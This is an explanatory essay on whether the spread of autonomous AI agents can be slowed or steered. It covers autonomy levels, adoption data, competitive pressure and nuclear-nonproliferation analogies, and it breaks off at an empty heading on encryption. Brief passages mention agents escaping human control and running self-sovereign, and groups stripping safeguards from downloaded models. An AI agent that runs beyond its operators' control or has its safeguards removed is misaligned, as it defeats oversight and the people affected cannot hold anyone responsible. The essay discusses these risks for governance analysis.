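# Can the spread of autonomous AI agents be slowed or steered, and what institutions does it call for?

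## What are autonomous AI agents, and how widely are they used?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text and is also used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps working until it finishes its task, gets stuck or reaches a limit that somebody set. An agent is more autonomous the more of this it does without a person's involvement. Companies began selling general-purpose agents in large numbers in 2024 and 2025, and people who study them disagree about whether anyone can still control how far they spread.

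### From language model to agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, checks the result, adjusts and repeats the cycle. According to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), grocery shopping was among the first errands that companies offered to have agents do.

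Suppose someone asks an AI system to order the ingredients for a vegetable lasagne for six, for under £30, with delivery on Thursday evening. A language model alone can only write a shopping list, because it has no connection to the shop. So the developer connects the model to ordinary software that supplies tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed format (to open a page, type a word or click a button, for example), the software executes it and returns the result as text or a picture of the screen. The model reads the result and writes the next command.

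The agent opens the supermarket's site, searches for lasagne sheets and puts a packet in the basket. Fresh spinach is out of stock. A fixed script would probably fail here, but the model reads the notice and searches for frozen spinach instead. The model does not retain the earlier steps, so the software keeps a running record, called the agent's memory, and feeds it back in each time. The record may also include notes from past errands, such as the delivery address or a guest's nut allergy. The full basket comes to £33, so the agent swaps the cheese for a cheaper brand. It then picks a delivery slot and reaches the payment page. Whether it stops to ask or pays with a stored card depends on how the developer built it and what the customer allowed. If it misread a packet size ten steps earlier, the customer may not notice until the delivery arrives on Thursday.

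Researchers need a more precise definition to count agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products and used a four-part test. A system had to do most of a task independently, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something in its surroundings, and cope with vague instructions across different kinds of task. A chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds fails because it doesn't change anything in its surroundings. The grocery agent passes if the same product can also do other kinds of task, such as booking a flight.

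### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do, and name each level after the user's role. They treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so the same grocery agent could work at any level.

| Level | Person's role | How the grocery order goes | What the person can do |
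|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person shops; the agent compares two brands on request | Everything; the agent acts only when the person calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They draft the list together and split the shopping between them | Take over any part at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and shops, and asks which cheese the guests like | Comment, pause the work, ask for changes |
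| 4 | Approver | The agent does it all, but asks for a password and a yes before paying | Approve or refuse at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent shops and pays, and keeps a log | Read the log, or switch the agent off |

The common phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" match these levels only loosely. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve an action before it happens, which applies to every action at Level 1 and to those on the approval list at Level 4. A human is *on the loop* when the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. At Level 5 that person can only switch the agent off, but at Levels 2 and 3 they can do much more. Both arrangements can occur in a single errand, as when a customer watches the agent click through a website, able to step in, and then must approve the payment. A company's claim that it keeps a human in the loop therefore means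 little unless it specifies which actions need approval.

Products on sale at the end of 2025 covered the whole scale. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Two of the browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. On business platforms, employees design the agent at Level 1 or 2, deciding what should trigger it and what it may access. The agent then often runs at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed database entry, with nobody present. The researchers found no documented way to stop the agent in four of the 30 products. They worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour, so the levels are based on the makers' own descriptions.

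### What "proliferation" can mean

The proliferation of agents can refer to any of three developments. The simplest is that more agents are in use, as more people and firms give them more tasks. The second is that more people and states are *able* to run a capable agent, whether or not they do so often. Open-weight models matter most here, because anyone can download their trained parameters and the maker cannot take them back. The third is the spread of agents that no one effectively controls. An owner might lose track of an agent, for example. In the extreme case, which some writers call a self-sovereign agent, the system pays for its own computing and keeps running without a human operator.

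Evidence about one of these may not settle another, so adoption figures are weak evidence about whether agents remain under control. Nearly all the products in the Index depend on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If that continues, the number of agents in use could grow a hundredfold and those three companies could still cut most of them off. A small group that downloads a strong model and removes its safeguards adds very little to any count of users, but it gains an ability that no supplier can revoke. An agent could also escape human control in a country where almost nobody uses agents.

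The possible responses also differ. *Slowing* means delaying the spread or limiting its extent, for example through a two-year moratorium on agents in retail banking. *Steering* means changing which kinds of agent companies build and where people use them, without necessarily reducing the number. For example, a regulator might let supermarkets deal with Level 4 shopping agents but not Level 5 ones. *Adapting* means accepting the spread and preparing for it. AI Frontiers describes proposals for this, such as identifiers that connect an agent's actions to a person or organisation, and ways to reverse certain actions. These categories can overlap. A rule requiring approval before every payment steers design, and probably also slows adoption because it makes agents less convenient.

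Writers disagree about whether anyone can do much to change the spread of autonomous agents. Some argue that keeping people in each decision is increasingly expensive, so agents will take over those decisions whatever governments or companies decide. Others reply that law and deliberate design choices can delay the process or steer it towards systems that leave decisions with people. Writers also disagree about which rules, registries, courts and technical systems would let people trace agents, hold someone responsible for them and govern their dealings with one another if their spread can be changed little or not at all. Someone who thinks slowing is hopeless has little to work on besides these institutions, but people who think it is possible may also want them early.

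### How far agents had spread by late 2026

Official statistics are the most careful source but the least helpful on agents, because statistical offices mostly ask about AI in general. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts the Canadian share at 19.2% in the spring of 2026, three times the share two years earlier. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, though only a tenth of those users described their use as extensive.

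Even these numbers depend heavily on method. A comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026) shows estimates of AI adoption in the United States ranging from 18% to 78%. The low figure counts every firm equally, while the high one comes from a different survey and weights firms by number of employees. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that weighting firms this way in a single Census survey raised the estimate from 18% to 32%. They report a response rate of around 10%.

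None of these surveys counts agents separately. A firm may count as an AI user whether its manager has a chatbot polish a letter or its agents process invoices overnight. Statistics Canada groups "virtual agents or chat bots" in one category, and the ONS list of technologies includes language models, image tools and robotics but not agents. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, did measure agent use, through 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses that it commissioned in early 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one business in ninety overall. The interviews ended in May 2025, before most of the growth that developers have since reported.

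Commercial surveys give far higher figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in some part of its business, a share far above that in any official survey of ordinary firms, so the sample is unlikely to represent the whole economy. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* reported that 79% of respondents to a November 2026 survey by the services company Genpact had agents in production, but only 20% said their organisation used them broadly and consistently. "In production" can evidently mean one tool in one department.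 The difference between large and small organisations in McKinsey's data seems more informative than either survey's headline figure.

Developers can measure actual use of their own products. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, an agent that began as a programming tool, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times the number in February. About a fifth were office and other knowledge workers. OpenAI also reports that the number of users outside software development at client organisations grew 189-fold from August 2025, though the multiple is so large mostly because there were few such users to begin with.

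A study by OpenAI and three universities, summarised in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), found that about 17% of people active on ChatGPT or Codex at organisations outside OpenAI used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. Yet Codex produced 63% of those organisations' output tokens, the fragments of text a model generates. An agent generates text at every step of a task, so a minority of users can account for most of the output. Using the token share to measure how many people have switched to agents would therefore greatly overstate the number.

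Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions, and each instruction led to around ten actions on average. On the five-level scale, the user's role looks more like that of a collaborator or consultant than an observer. The study covered only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. The agents with the least human involvement are likely to be in that excluded share.

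The same gap appears across the evidence. The Index counts products rather than use. It covered 67 agents in its first edition and 30 in its second because its criteria narrowed, and it leaves out agents that companies build for their own use. Nobody publishes the number of agents running at a given time, or the share of their actions that go ahead without a person's approval. When an agent runs on a downloaded model, the model's maker receives no usage figures. No official or commercial data series tracks agents outside anyone's control. Anthropic, which can observe more of this than almost anyone, wrote in February 2026 that "we know surprisingly little" about how people really use agents. Statistics Canada will begin publishing new statistics on business use of AI in 2027, but it did not promise a separate count of agents in its announcement.

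## Why might autonomous agents spread even where many people object?

The usual answer is competition. Firms, armies and governments might adopt agents that they would rather nobody used, because each fears losing ground to a rival that has them. The argument has four premises:

1. AI agents can do more, or do it more cheaply, than AI tools that wait for a person.
2. Whoever adopts agents therefore gains an advantage over those who do not.
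3. Rivals must follow, or they lose customers, money or territory.
4. No single company or country can stop this alone, because the others will carry on.

Two translation agencies might both prefer to keep a translator checking every page. But if one drops the check and cuts its price by a third, the other loses customers until it does the same, so both can end up with an arrangement neither wanted. Objections change this outcome only if they change what customers will pay for or lead to a rule that binds both agencies.

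### What an agent gains by not waiting

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to beat tools. A tool AI, in his sense, only works out an answer, such as the best route on a map, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent AI acts on its own answer.

His economic reason is that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If the human step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system therefore limits it to twice its present speed, however good the software becomes.

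The same rule explains why the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. Suppose an insurance claim takes 60 minutes, 50 for software to process it and 10 for a person to approve the result. Removing the person saves a sixth of the time. If the software becomes ten times faster, the claim takes 15 minutes, and removing the person saves two-thirds of the time, even though the approval takes no longer than before.

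Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the software and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human's job has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Chess is a favourable case for automation, though, because its rules never change, the result is clear within hours and losing a game does little harm.

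Agents may also spread for a less familiar, technical reason. Gwern argues that a system able to choose its own actions learns better, because it can pick which data to examine, how long to think and what to try next. For example, an engineer who wants to find the temperature at which a seal fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range, would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures. Choosing each temperature based on the last result can halve the range every time, so about ten tests are enough. In simple problems like this, reducing the error to ε takes roughly log(1/ε) trials instead of roughly 1/ε. Gwern also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and superhuman level only after playing against itself.

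He adds a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only give an answer, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. He notes that the agent must have enough experience to learn when it should not act. The proof doesn't cover what happens while the agent is learning, or who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

The technical argument supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's. Developers may well have to train models by letting them act, but customers can use the resulting models at any of the five levels of autonomy. AlphaGo took its actions on a simulated board, and a Go teacher could use the finished program purely as an adviser. Likewise, a model might choose its own training examples and still need a person's permission to spend £5. The reasons customers would choose the higher levels have to come from the economic argument.

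People who disagree about much else agree on that point. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction from AI, explains that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

Whether agents outperform tools depends on the task. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Its co-authors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists and prominent sceptics of rapid change. Two shopping agents might each get 90 orders in 100 right. If one fails only on frozen food, a shop can let it handle everything else alone, but if the other fails at random, someone has to check every order, and much of the saving disappears.

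Yet even sceptics now lend some support to the claim that agents do more than tools, at least for some software work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

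### A thousand rooms

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the economic argument to its extreme. They call the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a "false choice", arguing that somebody will build the agents anyway. Their company, Mechanize, sells simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. They would profit from the future they predict, which is a good reason to check their reasoning carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

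Barnett and colleagues compare two hypothetical ways to improve room cleaning. One is to give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, and the other is to build a robot that cleans the whole room by itself. The first method needs a person in every room, however good the equipment is. With the second, a manufacturer can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

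The example does show why full automation can grow faster than assistance. A firm that needs a worker for each room can expand only as fast as it hires, while one that uses robots can expand as fast as it buys them. But the thousand rooms need "zero human workers" only if nobody has to repair the robots, deal with breakages or help guests who don't want a machine near their luggage. Anyone can also see whether a room is clean, whereas a thousand automated divorce settlements would be much harder to inspect.

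Barnett and colleagues also state their conclusion more cautiously than their title suggests. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The writer Luke Drago and other critics dispute the historical cases offered in support, such as nuclear weapons and encryption. Even if the argument is right, it does not cover a technology that saves its users 3% and takes a decade to install.

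### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked out the mechanism behind such claims in 2015. He was responding to a dispute among historians. Some described technology as a force that carries societies along. Others, who studied inventions in detail, found only people making decisions based on their interests and ideas, and denied that technology has a direction of its own.

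Dafoe argues that both can be right at different scales. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that military and economic competition "forces us through". A community can use a new technology however it likes, or ignore it, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the community eventually has to copy that group or lose resources to it. Over centuries, the ways of living that survive tend to be those that competed well, whether or not anybody preferred them.

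His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers, who held power for some 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill largely disappeared. In 1853 the American naval commander Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Japan could no longer keep its old arrangement, and after about fifteen years of upheaval it set out to industrialise.

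The example also shows that the mechanism depends heavily on circumstances. A rival has to be near enough and interested enough to apply pressure, and the sea kept Japan's rivals away for two centuries. The disadvantage of holding out also has to become large. Dafoe describes how Britain kept local electricity systems, which suited its ideas of local democracy, until the Second World War made them too expensive. He accepts that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although he thinks claims about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

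The pace of competition may also vary over time. *Technological Change and the International System* summarises more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty important technologies over two centuries. Adoption rose and fell in waves, even after the study allowed for differences between countries and between technologies, and a machine's usefulness alone would not explain this pattern.

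Dafoe adds that people rarely wait for a rival to defeat them. Managers try to predict what competition will do to them and act first, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel before building the plane. Acting on predictions makes the mechanism faster but less accurate. A board that expects every competitor to have agents by next year may buy them before anyone knows whether they save money. Forecasts that adoption is inevitable can therefore cause some of it.

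### How large does the advantage have to be?

How soon fully automated firms catch up with the rest of a market depends on how much faster they grow. Suppose they hold 5% of the market and everyone else holds 95%, a ratio of 1 to 19. If the automated firms grow faster than the rest by a rate *g* each year, the ratio multiplies by (1 + *g*) annually. The two groups have equal shares when (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> = 19, which gives *t* = ln 19 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

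| Yearly growth advantage of automated firms | Their share after 10 years | Years until they hold half the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Never |
| 5% | 8% | 60 |
| 10% | 12% | 31 |
| 30% | 42% | 11 |
| 100% (they double relative to the rest) | 98% | 4.2 |

If automated firms grow 10% a year relative to other firms, they could remain a minority for most of a person's career. If they double each year relative to other firms, they take over within a typical government term. Someone could honestly call the takeover inevitable in either case.

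A tax or a liability rule can move a market from one row to another. Say an automated insurer spends £18 handling a claim and its competitors spend £20. If courts make the automated insurer pay for its agents' mistakes, and those payments average £2 a claim, its advantage disappears and its market share stays the same. A charge of £1 would only slow its growth. The tax or liability rule has to apply to every insurer that sells in the market, including foreign ones, or customers will move to a firm that avoids it.

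The model is too crude for the table to serve as a forecast. It assumes that conventional firms never change, but most would buy agents of their own before they lost half their customers, so automation would spread faster than the table implies. The advantage tends to shrink as more firms adopt the same agents, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. But it may grow each year if the agents keep getting better or cheaper.

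### Where the advantage is large, and where something offsets it

High-frequency trading is close to the ideal case for agents because prices change in fractions of a second, so a firm that waits for a person's approval misses the trade. Gwern notes that the same speed makes errors hard to stop, as at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted while its staff were still trying to understand the fault. A reckless firm becomes less competitive only after the damage is done, and only to the extent that it pays for that damage itself, so an agent whose mistakes mostly harm other people can look more competitive than it is.

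Armies face similar pressure with less law to restrain them. Gwern writes that American officials once insisted that a person would always be involved in any decision to use lethal force, yet by 2019 Pentagon documents discussed weapons that people would only audit afterwards. The claim that rivals must follow seems most convincing here, because no court can compel two hostile armies to keep the same slow procedure.

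Regulation can keep competition from forcing companies to automate, as it has with airline pilots. Airlines compete hard on price and autopilots have existed for decades, but large passenger jets still fly with two pilots because regulators require it. Since no airline may fly without pilots, none loses customers to a rival by keeping them. This would hold even if pilots no longer made flying safer overall. Gwern doubts that they do, observing that human error now causes most airline accidents, but the accident figures are weaker evidence than he suggests because they leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

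Buyers' preferences can have a similar effect. Software has long played better chess than any human, yet people still pay to watch humans play each other. Some parents will want a human teacher and some patients a human therapist, even at a higher price. We can't rely on such preferences for invoices or warehouse inventories, because hardly any customer knows or cares who did the work.

These cases also qualify the claim that no single country can stop the process. One country probably cannot prevent others from developing agents, but it can decide whether agents may approve mortgages or fly passengers within its own borders, because the customers are there. Its control is weakest over work that firms can easily buy from abroad, such as programming.

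A country that restricts agents widely may fall behind economically. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard. Look at India* (2025) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economic leadership goes more to countries that spread a technology widely and use it well than to those that invent it. If he is right, governments face more pressure to encourage adoption. But according to the article, diffusion depends on a country's institutions (its rules and incentives) as well as its companies' skills, so governments have some influence over how fast that pressure builds.

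### Do organisations adopt too slowly for any of this to matter soon?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will change the economy a great deal, but slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the innovation that turns it into products. Adoption follows when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion, the broader process by which use grows, may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their laws. In slides with the same title, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories and expects its effects to unfold over decades.

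The two researchers reject the idea that a technology's own logic determines what happens. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this rejection a core premise of their essay. It also notes that "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

Their strongest evidence comes from decisions where errors do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and they cite safety as a major reason. One newer product, a sepsis-detection tool from the health-software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it accounted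 for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, calls this evidence a relic of the 2010s. Hospitals hold long meetings before buying a sepsis tool, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It concludes that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that the caution of hospitals is weak evidence of that speed.

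Those figures show that individuals can take up AI very quickly without asking their employers, but they are much weaker evidence about autonomous agents. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment, so her use of AI is near the bottom of the autonomy scale. Aggressive adopters also don't set the pace in every industry. A software company that adopts agents aggressively can win customers around the world within months, but a hospital in Leeds that does the same cannot take over the patients of one in Bristol.

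In 2026, most American businesses still used no AI, and few British users called their use extensive, which supports the view that AI will spread slowly. But use is growing quickly, which supports the opposite view. Among British businesses with at least ten staff, the ratio of users to non-users grew by roughly 73% a year between late 2023 and June 2026, and the number of people using OpenAI's coding agent grew even faster. Existing firms can evidently start using AI long before an automated rival drives them out.

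Adoption seems to be difficult in large companies for ordinary reasons. Will Larson, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that it takes knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and routine IT work. One or two people at a young company may cover all three, whereas a large company needs three departments to cooperate. This suggests that small firms would be ahead, but in McKinsey's survey the largest organisations were well ahead in scaling up agents. Both could be true, since a large company has more departments and so more chances for at least one project to succeed, while its overall use may still be shallow.

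In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth remained average, unemployment stayed below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. These figures count against claims that agents had already replaced workers on a large scale. But they are a poor measure of how many agents are running, because a company can use agents to process its invoices for years without visibly affecting national unemployment.

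The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which matter more than their size suggests. AI companies can adopt agents quickly because they face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model before anyone else can buy it. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not delay them.

### "Inevitable in the end" and the next ten years

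Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation. They expect AI to assist workers in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, and they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Gwern also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", although he thinks the pressure will remain. He directs readers to the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win economically after all.

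Even if full automation is inevitable, whether to delay it is a separate question as long as delay is possible. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they also argue that full automation is desirable and should come sooner, citing material abundance and medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives. A reader who doubts that those benefits would be widely shared, or who wants time to make agents safer, could accept their whole account of competition and still support a ten-year delay. Japan's policy of keeping out guns eventually collapsed, but only after several generations had lived and died under it.

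Over the coming decade, the competitive argument is most useful for predicting change in particular markets. It predicts rapid change in programming and trading, where firms can expand quickly and buyers care mainly about results, and much less in aviation or medicine as long as the same rules bind every competitor. To test these predictions, researchers would need to measure, in each industry, how much faster firms with autonomous agents grow than similar firms that keep people involved in decisions. Surveys that ask whether a business uses "AI" don't measure this.

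Slow adoption by businesses would offer little protection against people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology, and that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. A small criminal group could be running agents as capable as any insurer's long before 2036, even if automated firms still held only 5% of the insurance market that year.

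## What does the record of restraining other technologies show?

Barnett and colleagues support their economic argument with history. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but never keep it from the valley floor. They argue that technologies arrive in an order nobody chooses, and that attempts to hold back a powerful technology fail. The second claim matters more for AI agents, because companies have already invented them and the open question is how far they will spread.

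### Do technologies arrive in a fixed order?

Separate inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

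If Alexander Graham Bell had refused on principle to develop the telephone, Americans would have had Elisha Gray's instead. This is a problem for any engineer who hopes to stop a technology by refusing to work on it. It is much weaker evidence against a rule that binds everyone, because nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray. The list of simultaneous inventions also omits any device that several people could have built but nobody did.

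Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence from civilisations that had no contact with each other. The society Hernán Cortés met in Mexico in 1519 had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and they count the wheel among the things distant civilisations developed independently.

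The wheel is a poor example. In *Technocalvinism*, his October 2025 reply, Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, although the Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push a handcart, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

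He is right that similar societies do not always use the same devices. But he offers no evidence that anyone in Mexico considered and rejected carts, so the case is little evidence about deliberate restraint. The Aztecs also managed without carts while none of their neighbours had them. That ended when the Spanish conquered the country and brought their own, which is roughly what Dafoe's account of competition would predict.

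### Failed restraints, and two exceptions

Barnett and colleagues list four attempts to restrain a technology that they consider failures. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing presses but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and many governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons.

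The two older attempts at restraint had mixed results. Protestantism spread across northern Europe, but the authorities in Spain and Italy largely suppressed it. Despite the British ban, Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning machine. By then British mills had been using such machines for nearly two decades. It is hard to know how much of that delay the ban caused, since a new country also needed money and skilled mechanics.

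Nuclear power and human cloning seem to contradict their thesis, and they have an explanation for each. Many countries have limited nuclear power, but those countries lost little by doing so because they could burn coal or gas instead. Nobody has cloned a human being, but a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Drago's best answer is that people can create substitutes, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a fact of nature. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with coal. They now compete on price, after decades in which governments spent heavily on subsidies and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as production grew. But coal and oil are still in wide use. An AI assistant that waits for a person's decision may also be a less close replacement for an agent than a solar panel is for a coal plant,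 since those two supply the same electricity.

He also objects that nothing could prove the thesis wrong, because whether a technology spreads is taken as proof of whether its advantage was decisive. This is fair if people judge the advantage afterwards, but the thesis becomes testable if they judge it first. Barnett and colleagues do so in one case, nuclear weapons, which they give as an example of technologies with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities". They call such technologies the true test of human control.

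### Nuclear weapons

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted building atomic weapons once it was able to. Many experts agreed with him, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963). In 1966 the analyst Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 by 1995.

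There are nine. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that those nine held 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026.

Kennedy had added "unless we are successful", so he was partly warning of a future he hoped to prevent. American intelligence was also more accurate than the public forecasts. Miller (2021) checked close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct, with most of the errors in the early years.

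The worst forecasts shared a fault that Yusuf describes as an emphasis on technology over intent. Experts listed the countries that *could* build a bomb and assumed that they would. The secret Pentagon study behind Kennedy's warning was more careful. Its table, reproduced in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), put Canada one or two years from a first test and Sweden two or three, but rated Canada's motivation "very low" and Sweden's "unclear". Neither country ever tested a weapon. The study named eight countries that might join the nuclear powers within a decade, and four of them (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually did.

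Some countries began pursuing nuclear weapons and then stopped. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired usable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, built six bombs, ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled them.

Secrecy about bomb design does not explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb using only published sources, and a third later joined them. According to the National Security Archive (2025), this project, known as the Nth Country Experiment, took about three years. A laboratory official then told the physicists that their device would have exploded with a force of roughly the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

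Three people could work out the design of a nuclear weapon in an office, but they had no plutonium. They estimated that to make 50 kilograms of it, a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus several hundred staff and $10 million a year to run them. The Archive still considers access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the explosion, the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

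A large plant is also hard to hide. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a secret weapons programme alongside it more likely to be detected. A country with reactors has more foreign suppliers and inspectors looking at what it does, although it also has more of the skills and equipment needed to build weapons.

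Scarce material is only part of the explanation, and perhaps a shrinking part. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and concludes that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make a bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* counts about two dozen countries that keep some capacity to build one as a precaution, though most of them evidently prefer not to build it.

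Governments helped create that preference. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them some of the security that a bomb would have provided. The two superpowers, hostile in almost everything else, cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Lavoy, a 1985 American intelligence review found that the incentives to build a bomb had been weaker than analysts once thought, and that the drawbacks of trying had grown.

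The true test that Barnett and colleagues chose counts partly against their view. Nuclear weapons gave an overwhelming military advantage, yet nearly all countries have gone without them. Several determined governments acquired them anyway, including poor and isolated North Korea. Restraint kept the number of owners low, which is valuable if each additional owner adds to the danger, but much less so if even one owner is too many.

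### Strong encryption

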